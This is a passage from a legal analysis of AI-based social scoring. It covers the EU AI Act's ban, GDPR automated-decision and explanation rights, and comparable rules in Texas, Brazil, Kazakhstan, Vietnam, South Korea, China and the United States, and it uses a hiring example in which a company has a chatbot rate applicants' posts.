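Much of the ban's wording fits this practice, because the company evaluates people over time, scores them and restricts them because of the score. But the restrictions apply within the same service where the conversations took place, as with the marketplace's suspensions, and the European Commission expects providers to act on misuse they learn of. Taking features away from a user who keeps asking how to poison somebody is proportionate.

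Alerting the police is harder to classify because the consequences reach the user at home. On a literal reading, a police visit and a conversation with a chatbot are different social contexts. But the Commission mostly asks whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose, and a written plan to attack somebody is obviously connected to preventing the attack. The Commission takes a similar approach to scoring by the police themselves. Based on the text and the Guidelines, both the restrictions and the alerts are outside the ban, as long as the alerts concern credible threats.

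A serious objection is that the Commission's explanation of the unrelated-context test also covers data used in a way that leads to generalised surveillance, and a company that scores every conversation of every user is not far from that. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. The strength of the objection depends on what the second model looks for. If it searches for a short list of dangerous acts, it resembles a fraud check at a bank. If it also rated users on their political views or mental health, the objection would be much stronger, because the company's safety purpose would no longer explain the data it used.

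Suppose a user who has never threatened anybody writes for months about a divorce and about being angry with a former partner. The model labels the user "volatile" and sets the score at 0.95, and the employee who reads the conversations alerts the police, who visit. The visit is out of proportion to anything the user did. Like the recruiter, the company acted on a guess about character, but the outcome for the person was worse. The Commission insists, in explaining the Act's separate ban on predicting crimes, that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and the same idea fits the disproportion test. The ban on social scoring probably covers this version, but the employee's review leaves some doubt. If the employee read the messages properly and had good reason to fear for the former partner, a court might find that the alert rested on a human judgement and that the score played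 only a small part.

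## If the ban does not apply, which other European rules do?

An online marketplace that suspends cheating users because of their trust scores does not break the ban, but it still uses personal data to evaluate every user. The GDPR covers that evaluation whether or not the software counts as AI and whether or not anyone is treated worse as a result. It binds the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the hiring example, that is the company. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's main rules is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is a little over half the maximum under the ban.

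### What the GDPR requires of any profile

A controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. A company that reads an applicant's forum posts will usually have none of these, so it would have to rely on its own legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, set out three conditions for this. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the applicant's interests and rights must not take precedence.

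Hiring reliable people is a legitimate interest. The company would find it harder to show that it needs a chatbot's opinion of an applicant's forum posts, because such opinions predict character only slightly better than chance and a former employer could probably tell it more. An applicant who posted under a pseudonym could also argue that nobody on the forum expected an employer to read the posts. So the rating may be unlawful under the GDPR even if it leads to no worse treatment because the company still interviews the applicant.

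The GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation* also requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not process them further in an incompatible way. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a clear link between this principle and the unrelated-context test. Purpose limitation is most useful inside an organisation, for instance when a manager wants to decide on a promotion using what staff told the company's chatbot about burnout. It is weaker against a company that copies public posts itself. The company can say that it collected them for recruitment from the start, but that argument fails under the unrelated-context test.

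The GDPR gives some kinds of data extra protection. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal somebody's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The prohibition also covers inferences. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about declarations of interests, that the name of a person's partner falls under Article 9 if it indirectly reveals sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong.

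These rulings matter for chatbots, which often give more information than the user asked for. If a recruiter asks a chatbot only about an applicant's reliability and its answer includes that the applicant "seems depressed", the company probably holds health data, even if the claim is wrong. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but an applicant who wrote about sleepless nights in a forum has not published a diagnosis.

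The company must also tell the applicant what it has done. A controller that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person must inform that person, normally within a month, and anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds on them. Rejected applicants rarely learn that a recruiter consulted a chatbot, and these rules could partly solve that problem if companies obey them. But the duty to inform is easy to ignore when a recruiter pastes posts into a chat window and closes it.

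### Article 22 beside the ban

Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

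| | The ban, Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | An AI system | Any automated processing |
| What the system does | Evaluates or classifies people from data over a period | Takes a decision, with or without profiling |
| Human involvement | Does not prevent the ban from applying if the score mattered enough | Takes the decision outside Article 22 if it is meaningful |
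| Effect on the person | Any detrimental or unfavourable treatment | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones |
| Further condition | Unrelated context, or unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None |
| Exceptions | None | Contract, law or explicit consent |
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers | Controllers |

The ban and Article 22 of the GDPR each cover cases that the other misses. Suppose the company lets a chatbot read only CVs and automatically rejects everybody it rates below 6. The ban probably does not apply, since a CV comes from the context of looking for work and the company may have good reasons for its criteria. Article 22 does apply, and recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Suppose instead that a recruiter weighs a chatbot's rating of forum posts against two references before rejecting somebody. Article 22 probably does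 not apply because a person made the decision, but the ban still can apply.

If the recruiter simply confirms the chatbot's rating, both rules can apply. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself be the decision when its recipient relies on it heavily.

The exceptions in Article 22 are of limited use to an employer. An applicant who fears rejection can hardly refuse consent, so the consent is rarely free. The contract exception requires the automated decision to be necessary, and a company with 50 applicants could read the applications itself. A company with 50,000 has a better case. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters more to public bodies. A member state could pass a law that lets a benefits office decide claims automatically, with suitable safeguards, but the law could not authorise anything that the ban prohibits.

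### The right to an explanation

The leading case on explanations of automated decisions concerns a woman identified as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019.

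The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and little else. The score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the operator had turned her down because of the assessment. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, nevertheless decided that the agency had explained enough. CK sued again, and the court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In the expert's view, the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check this information.

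In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The explanation has to show which personal data the company used, and the company cannot refuse to give one because its system is complex. The court suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

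The agency also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the assessment that led to her being denied the contract. A company cannot refuse outright by citing trade secrets. It must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

### Explaining a language model's verdict

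If the hiring company automatically rejects an applicant because a chatbot rated their reliability 4 out of 10, and the applicant asks why, asking the chatbot for its reasons and forwarding the answer should not be enough by itself. The judgment requires the company to explain the procedure "actually applied". A language model can write plausible reasons for almost any rating, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it arrived at the 4.

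Publishing the model's internal numbers would be no better, even if the company had them, because nobody could understand billions of numbers. The judges' suggestion of explaining how different data would change the result is more practical. The company can repeat the same instruction to the chatbot with some of the messages removed. If the rating rises from 4 to 7 without the twelve messages about missed deadlines and stays at 4 without the messages about football, the company can tell the applicant which messages affected the rating and by how much.

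If forty messages all give the same impression, removing any one of them changes nothing, and this test would lead the company to conclude wrongly that none mattered. The company therefore has to remove messages in groups, by topic or by month, and the explanation depends somewhat on how it groups them. The test also shows what changed the result, but not why the model treats missed deadlines as a sign of unreliability. A national court might accept that, since the person learns enough to object that the deadlines were in a hobby project.

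The company also has to keep the original answer. If it reruns the prompt months later on a newer model and gets a 7, it will, like Dun & Bradstreet, have a good score that doesn't match the rejection. It would have to disclose the original 4 and explain the difference. Saving the prompt, the posts, the answer and the model version on the day would avoid this, and would also help if an authority investigated the company under the ban.

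The right to this explanation is certain only when the decision falls under Article 22. The GDPR requires the information "at least" in those cases, so it is unclear whether someone rejected by a human recruiter can claim it too. The rating is personal data that the company generated about the applicant, so the applicant can ask for a copy regardless of who made the decision, as long as the company still has it.

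### Whether Article 22 has changed

Article 22 has not changed. In 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package on data rules, also called the Digital Omnibus but separate from the AI Act amendments. Under the proposal, a significant decision could rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

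Logically, the two versions forbid the same decisions, although a court might read exceptions to a right more strictly than conditions for a permission. The Commission also wanted a smaller change that could matter more to employers. An automated decision would count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would weaken the argument that a company with 50 applicants does not need automated decisions because it could read the applications itself.

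The member states resisted the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop it, and a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, kept the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions. But the later draft's recitals still state that a decision can be automated even if a human could make it. They add that a company choosing among equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. A chatbot that reads forum posts would be more intrusive than software that checks CVs for a required qualification.

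The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament should settle its own position in February. The institutions then have to negotiate, so the final text could still be quite different.

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's position would also add an article expressly allowing companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interests, while people would keep their right to object. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, so the hiring company would have to justify reading the posts. A narrow exception would allow sensitive data left in training data by accident, but the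 recitals of the May draft exclude sensitive data that users enter in prompts. Companies could also refuse unfounded or excessive access requests more easily, which might make it harder for rejected applicants to find out about a rating.

The Commission and the data protection authorities are still writing joint guidance on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*, that they do not intend to wait for the new legislation. In June, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in *A view from Brussels* (2026) that a draft could appear soon, with a final version expected by the end of the year. The guidance is difficult to write because the laws have different starting points. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with some concern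 for individual rights, and the GDPR as a direct protection of those rights. A company that rates applicants therefore has to consider both the safety of its tool and the rights of the applicants.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act allows many scoring systems but imposes strict duties on them. Annex III lists the uses these duties cover, including recruitment, staff evaluation, exams, public benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software and credit scoring that denies people a loan among its examples. A marketplace's trust scores and a furniture shop's personalised prices are not on the list in Annex III.

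These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU institutions agreed in May to postpone them, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A system on the list can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Article 6(3) excludes any listed system that profiles people from this exemption, using the GDPR's definition of profiling. A program that converts CVs to a common format could therefore be exempt, but one that rates applicants' reliability is always high-risk, even if the company says the rating is only a first impression for the recruiter.

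A general-purpose chatbot is not sold for recruitment, but under Article 25, a company that gives it that purpose takes on the provider's duties. The company would then have to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, write technical documentation and register it. Reusing a saved instruction for every applicant arguably changes the chatbot's purpose, but it is less clear whether typing one question about one applicant does.

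The original provider normally has to help by supplying information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms. An employer who ignores that sentence then has to document a model that it did not build and cannot inspect, which few employers could do. Most will realistically have to buy a dedicated product or avoid using the chatbot to assess people.

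Article 86 of the Act will add a right to an explanation that covers more cases than the GDPR's. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain what role a listed high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so the right applies even if a recruiter made the decision. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, people will in practice probably have to wait until December 2027 for it as well.

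### The neighbouring bans

Two other bans in Article 5 could cover profiling that is not social scoring. One is point (d), which prohibits using AI to predict whether somebody will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A chatbot's judgement that somebody is "the type to steal" would be a typical case for the ban, whereas a written threat is a fact on which a human could base an assessment. Because of the word "solely", point (d) is easier to avoid than the social scoring ban in point (c), since adding one relevant fact may be enough.

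Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act prohibits biometric categorisation systems that infer somebody's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as a face. The ban applies even if the system produces no score and the person is not treated worse. If a recruiter uploaded an applicant's photo and asked a chatbot to guess the applicant's religion, the ban might apply, though the chatbot's provider could argue that it did not offer the system for that purpose. The ban would not cover guessing the applicant's religion from forum messages, because text is not biometric data, but Article 9 of the GDPR would still restrict it.

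### Credit, prices and advertising

Consumer law is stricter than the ban for some companies. The Consumer Credit Directive's rule against taking data from social networks covers applicants whether or not they get the loan, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can also ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person review the result. This threshold is much lower than that of Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so consumers keep these rights even if a bank employee approves the software's recommendation. Mortgages fall under a separate directive.

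A shop that charges a hurried parent more for a cot must disclose that it personalised the price by automated means. It does not have to reveal what it inferred about the customer or what others pay, so the customer cannot easily contest the price. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive offers more protection if the shop misleads or pressures the customer. An assistant that learned about a bereavement and used it to push an expensive funeral might break that directive, even if a court considered the price difference too small for the ban to apply. The directive is of little use to a rejected job applicant, because it protects people as consumers.

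The Digital Services Act restricts advertising on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms may not use profiling based on sensitive data to target adverts, and they may not show minors any adverts based on profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that the rule on sensitive data applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis under the GDPR, such as the user's consent.

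The EDPB also says that a recommender system, which chooses what each user sees, may be making "decisions" under Article 22 when the consequences for somebody are serious. Hiding job adverts from a user it has classified as unreliable might qualify. The EDPB advises platforms not to rely on the Digital Services Act alone to justify permanently storing their estimates of users' ages. These rules apply to a chatbot's persona of its user only if the service counts as an online platform, which broadly means that it publishes what users post. A chatbot that talks privately with one person at a time may not count as one.

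## How do other jurisdictions draw the line?

Several legislatures outside the EU have written rules on social scoring, and some of them borrowed the wording of Article 5(1)(c). The rules differ in whom they bind, what they count as scoring, what harm they require, and whether they deal with general-purpose AI. This section compares them using the recruitment case, in which a private company has a chatbot rate applicants' trustworthiness from their social media posts and interviews only those who score at least 6 out of 10. The EU's ban probably covers this company.

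### Bans that bind only the state

The closest copy of the European ban is in Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026 and is now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. Its section on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The section binds only a "governmental entity", meaning state and local bodies other than public universities and hospital districts, so it does not cover private companies.

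The original Texas bill already had this limit. It also had the European words "over a certain period of time", which lawmakers later removed. A Texas agency could therefore break the state's ban by scoring someone on a single email, which the European ban would not normally cover.

The Texas ban is wider than Article 5(1)(c) in other ways too. It covers a social score or a "similar categorical estimation or valuation", so an official who is told that someone is "low trust" could hardly argue that the label is not a score. The ban applies if the score "may result in" worse treatment, even if none has happened, much as the European Commission reads Article 5(1)(c). Its disproportion test compares the treatment with the person's behaviour "or characteristics", so it can apply to a score based on personality alone. Texas also adds a third kind of harm, the infringement of any right under the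 federal or state constitution or ordinary law.

The Texas ban applies only if an agency uses the system with the intent to calculate or assign a score. If a city's recruitment office pastes an applicant's posts into a chatbot and asks for a rating from 1 to 10, the intent is obvious. If it asks only what the applicant is like, and the chatbot adds an unrequested "4 out of 10", the city could say that it never meant to score anybody, a defence that a European deployer does not have.

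Enforcement is also milder. Only the state's attorney general can act, people who received a bad score cannot sue under the Act, and an agency has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can take it to court. The penalty for a violation the agency cannot correct is $80,000 to $200,000. The company behind the chatbot faces little legal risk, since the Act protects a defendant from liability when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way.

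Private companies in Texas must still obey a separate section that forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against groups such as women or older people. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent. An applicant who showed that the chatbot gave women lower ratings would also have to show that the company intended this.

Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, also aims its scoring ban at the state. Article 13 would stop public authorities from evaluating, classifying or ranking people by their social behaviour or personality (reprinted in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, 2025, by the civil society coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede). The ban would apply only if the authority uses a "universal" score to decide on access to goods, services and public policies, and does so in an illegitimate or disproportionate way. The bill has no unrelated-context test.

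The word "universal" greatly narrows this ban. A benefits office that used a chatbot to rate its claimants from their social media posts could argue that the score served only one programme and so was not universal. The limit to public authorities, which EU lawmakers dropped, has attracted less opposition in Brazil. The coalition proposed rewriting most of Article 13 but left the scoring ban unchanged. It wanted credit scoring restored to the list of high-risk systems, because such scores can discriminate and people need credit to exercise other rights.

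The coalition's objection to some of the neighbouring bans is also relevant to Texas. Several of those bans cover only systems made "with the purpose of" causing a certain harm, and the coalition argues that purpose is subjective and hard to prove, so developers have less reason to build in safeguards. One rule in the bill could still reach the makers of chatbots. It requires developers to take measures to curb banned uses of their systems, but the article does not specify which measures, and the ban on scoring covers only public authorities.

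Brazil's bill is not yet law. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025, according to the official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying the Chamber was still drafting its text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill was still in the Chamber in November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). The scoring ban could therefore change before it takes effect.

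Until then, the rejected applicant in Brazil has to rely on the general data protection law. It lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, expressly including those that define their professional profile or aspects of their personality. A company that rejects everybody rated below 6 without further thought makes such a decision. The applicant can ask for a review, but the law does not forbid the rating.

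### A ban that requires no harm

Article 17 of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prohibits creating or operating AI systems that can assess and classify people over a certain period based on their social behaviour or their known, assumed or predicted characteristics. It binds private companies as well as the state. It does not mention a score or worse treatment, and it contains neither of the European tests. The law was in force by January 2026, according to Mammadov's *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law* (2026).

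Without those tests, Kazakhstan's ban has no obvious way to separate social scoring from credit scoring. A bank that classifies borrowers by years of repayments is also assessing people over time on known characteristics. Lawmakers allowed exceptions in other laws, so a bank needs a statute that permits its scoring. In the EU, the same bank could instead argue that its data are relevant and its refusals proportionate. Kazakhstan's method is clearer when a statute exists, but harsh when lawmakers have not anticipated a case.

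The ban also depends on whether a system has certain "functional capabilities". It is more sensible to read these as functions that somebody has built or set up than as everything the system can do. Every capable chatbot can classify a person from years of posts, so the literal reading would prohibit nearly all general-purpose AI in the country. Lawmakers cannot have intended that, because the law is also meant to encourage the use of AI and sets up a national platform for it. The company in the example set up such a function by writing the instruction and choosing the cut-off of 6, so the ban probably covers the company unless another law permits the practice. The chatbot's provider has a good argument that it built no such function.

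The provider must still assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, and if it identifies a risk of a prohibited practice, it must act immediately, suspending the system if necessary. The law does not name general-purpose AI, and its definition of a model refers to software for "specialized tasks", which does not describe a chatbot well. But it also defines a "text request" that a user sends to an AI system, so lawmakers clearly had chatbots in mind.

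The law protects the applicant less than its broad ban suggests. It gives "the user" about whom somebody decides a right to learn how a system processed their data and how to object, but it defines a user as a person who uses the system to perform a task, which here is the recruiter. The penalties do not match the ban either. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes two offences, failing to disclose AI-generated content and causing harm through AI, which includes producing false or discriminatory information. An applicant might argue that a wrong rating is false information. For a first violation, an individual pays 64,875 tenge, far less than the European maximum of €35 million.

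### Countries that regulate scoring without banning it

Vietnam considered banning some social scoring but left the ban out of its final AI law. The government's draft of September 2025 would have prohibited social credit scoring that leads to unfair discrimination, according to *Vietnam* (2025), a summary by the law firm DFDL. The National Assembly adopted the law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. In VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's translation, the list of prohibited acts includes deception, the exploitation of vulnerable people and harmful fake content, but not social scoring. The law also has no category of "unacceptable" risk like the EU's, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

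Some of the acts on the list could still cover a bad case of scoring. The list prohibits misusing AI to infringe the legitimate rights of others and operating an AI system with data in a way that violates data protection law. The second rule matters for the company in the example because Vietnam's personal data law, in force since January 2026, limits what employers may do with applicants' data. If the company processed an applicant's posts without a legal basis, it would also commit a prohibited act under the AI law. The applicant's objection would then concern how the company obtained and used the posts, not whether losing the interview was disproportionate.

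The duties for high-risk systems do not help the applicant. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has applied since August. Only listed systems carry the heavier duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The list covers six sectors, including education, banking and transport, but not employment. It includes some scoring by the state, such as software that scores applications for support under policies for ethnic minorities, or that stops benefit payments on suspicion of fraud without anyone checking first.

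Many entries apply only if no human reviews the result. For instance, a bank's credit scoring system is on the list only if it makes the final decision on loans above a certain amount and no credit officer approves them. A bank can therefore keep its system off the list by having an officer approve each decision. Whether the officer ever disagrees with the system does not seem to matter, but an EU authority would ask about it.

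A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot in Vietnam normally adopts the provider's risk classification. If the company changes what the system does and creates new or higher risks, it must work with the provider to reclassify the system. Using a writing assistant to judge people's character seems to be such a change. But hiring is not on the high-risk list, so reclassification would probably not trigger the high-risk duties.

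South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has no list of banned practices. It classifies AI used for evaluations that significantly affect people's rights, such as hiring and loan screening, as "high-impact". Operators of such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and explain the results as far as is technically possible. The Act also requires businesses to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and it sets extra safety duties for the largest models. These disclosure and safety rules apply to general-purpose AI, but they don't limit what users can ask it to judge.

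In the example, the chatbot's rating looks like an evaluation for hiring, but it is less clear who has to comply. The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, and a company that uses another company's chatbot for its own recruitment may be only a customer. The applicant has a stronger claim under the Personal Information Protection Act, which lets people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights, or demand an explanation. Here too, the company can weaken the claim by having a recruiter take a real part in the decision.

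### International texts

UNESCO has the broadest statement against social scoring. Its 193 member states, including China, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Unlike Texas and Brazil, UNESCO did not limit this to governments, and unlike the EU, it did not require harm. But the recommendation is not binding and does not define social scoring, so a state can easily support it while deciding that its own practices are something else.

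The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it but does not ban scoring. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States could therefore disagree about whether a chatbot's rating of job applicants is such a use.

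The convention applies directly to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each state can choose to apply the convention's obligations or to address the risks through other measures. The applicant would therefore have to look at national law before using the convention against the company.

### China

China's social credit system, which has no single citizen score, would mostly fall outside a ban like the EU's. Government bodies share records of unpaid taxes, safety violations and fraud, and an entry on one agency's blacklist can lead to restrictions by others. Some of these restrictions resemble the treatment in unrelated contexts that the EU's ban targets, as when the court blacklist bars debtors from flying. But that restriction follows from a court's finding and involves no AI system or score.

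Popular accounts of a single Chinese citizen score draw on local experiments and a private product. The best-known experiment, in the city of Rongcheng, started residents on 1,000 points and added or deducted points for their conduct. Sesame Credit, a commercial score run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, rewards users with benefits such as rentals without a deposit. In 2019 the central planning agency said cities could tie personal scores to rewards but not to punishments. Since 2021 the central government has published lists of the information that counts and the penalties that agencies may impose. In March 2025 the leadership issued 23 further measures for the social credit system, including rules on how people and companies can repair a bad record.

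These limits apply to the state's system. A private employer that has a chatbot rate applicants is subject to the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which resembles the GDPR. Automated decisions must be transparent and fair, and companies may not use them to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. People can demand an explanation of a decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse it if it was made by automated means alone. Companies must assess the effects on people before they start making automated decisions.

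The law allows a company to process information that people have published themselves, within a reasonable scope and unless they object, but requires their consent if the processing has a major effect on their rights. Losing a job interview arguably has such an effect. If so, the company breaks the law by rating an applicant's public posts without consent, even if it has good reasons for rejecting the applicant. Consent would remove this violation, but it is not a defence under the EU's ban.

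China also has rules specifically for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The April 2023 draft would have forbidden providers from profiling users based on what they typed. The final version dropped this ban but still forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping records that identify users. The draft rule would have directly banned persona inference by chatbots, but only for their own users, so it would not have protected a job applicant whose posts a recruiter pasted into a chatbot.

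### Older law in the United States

The United States has no federal ban on social scoring, but since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has regulated much of the trade in judgements about people. The Act covers "consumer reports", which include information on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that is meant for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or similar matters, such as renting a home. These categories are at least as broad as the personal and personality characteristics in the European ban, and they easily cover a trust score.

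The Act allows such reports but sets conditions for selling and using them. Before obtaining a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must give them a copy. The firm that sells the report must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible and must investigate if the applicant disputes it.

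These rules apply only when one party supplies a report to another. The Act covers "consumer reporting agencies" and their customers. An agency collects or evaluates information about people in order to provide reports to others. The company in the example typed the posts into the chatbot itself, so the Act could cover it only if the chatbot's provider counted as an agency. The company is probably outside the Act, because the provider does not run its chatbot for the purpose of supplying reports on people, and the company brought the information itself. These points seem to outweigh the argument that the provider is an agency because it takes payment, evaluates information about a person and returns the result to an employer. If the company bought the same rating from a background-check firm, the Act would cover both of them.

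Terms of use may not protect a provider. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo, which compiled profiles of people from sources including social networks, paid $800,000 to settle a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case. Spokeo had told customers not to use its profiles for hiring, but it had also marketed them to recruiters, and the FTC treated it as a consumer reporting agency anyway. A chatbot provider that advertised its product for vetting applicants would be in a similar position.

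In January 2026, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in a California court on behalf of a wider group, claiming that its AI scores of job applicants are consumer reports. Eightfold's software helps large employers find and rank candidates. According to the complaint, the company gathers information about applicants from outside their applications and scores each from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. The plaintiffs say Eightfold never told applicants about the scores or let them correct errors. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it works with data that candidates share or its customers provide.

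The dispute is over whether a vendor like Eightfold provides employers with a tool or a report. The vendor can argue that it only supplies software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants. The plaintiffs argue that a score drawing on outside data is a report, because it contains information the employer never had. If a court accepted their theory, many hiring tools would fall under rules on notice and correction. The ruling would do little about employers that ask a general-purpose chatbot to assess applicants, which requires no vendor's data.

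California's new rules come closer to covering that employer. The state's privacy agency finalized regulations on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. These businesses must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result, and in many cases let people opt out.

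The company in the example would fall under these rules if a score below 6 ended the application. It might try to use the exception for hiring, which removes the right to opt out. The exception applies only if the business uses the system solely to assess whether somebody can do the job, and the system works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. A rating of trustworthiness from social media would probably not qualify, because it is barely better than chance. The company could avoid the rules if a recruiter who understood the rating and had the authority to overrule it weighed it against other information. In the EU, involving such a recruiter would not by itself be enough to escape the ban.

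In the table, "outside" means the scoring rule in question does not cover the company, although other laws may. The results are interpretations of the legal texts, not rulings.

| Regime | Who is bound | What counts as scoring | Harm required | General-purpose AI | The company in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 5(1)(c) | Providers and deployers, public and private | Evaluation over time that produces a social score | Worse treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified or disproportionate | Included, in the Commission's view | Probably caught |
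| Texas: AI governance act | State and local government | Evaluation meant to produce a social score or similar valuation | As in the EU, or infringement of a right; possible harm is enough | No special rule; suppliers not liable for others' misuse | Outside |
| Brazil: bill 2338/2023, not yet law | Public authorities | A "universal" score for access to goods, services and policies | Illegitimate or disproportionate use | Developers must curb banned uses | Outside; applicant can request a review under data protection law |
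| Kazakhstan: AI law | Anyone who creates or operates a system | Assessing and classifying people over time | None | Not named; literal wording would cover most chatbots | Probably caught, unless another law permits it |
| Vietnam: AI law | No scoring ban | Not defined | Not applicable | Deployer takes over the provider's risk classification | Outside; data protection law applies |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | No scoring ban; duties for AI businesses | Hiring and loan evaluations are "high-impact" | Not applicable | Disclosure and safety duties | Allowed; duties may not reach the company |
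| UNESCO recommendation | Nobody | Not defined | None | No special rule | Arguably contrary to it, without legal effect |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Left to each state | Left to each state | No special rule | Depends on national law |
| China: personal information law | Anyone who processes personal data | Automated decisions about people | Major effect on rights, for the right to refuse | Separate rules for generative AI | Probably needs the applicant's consent |
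| United States: Fair Credit Reporting Act | Sellers of reports and their customers | Reports on character or reputation for jobs, credit or housing | None | No special rule | Probably outside; covered if it buys the rating |
| California: rules from January 2027 | Larger businesses | Automated decisions that replace human judgement | A significant decision, such as on a job | No special rule | Covered; must give notice and probably an opt-out |
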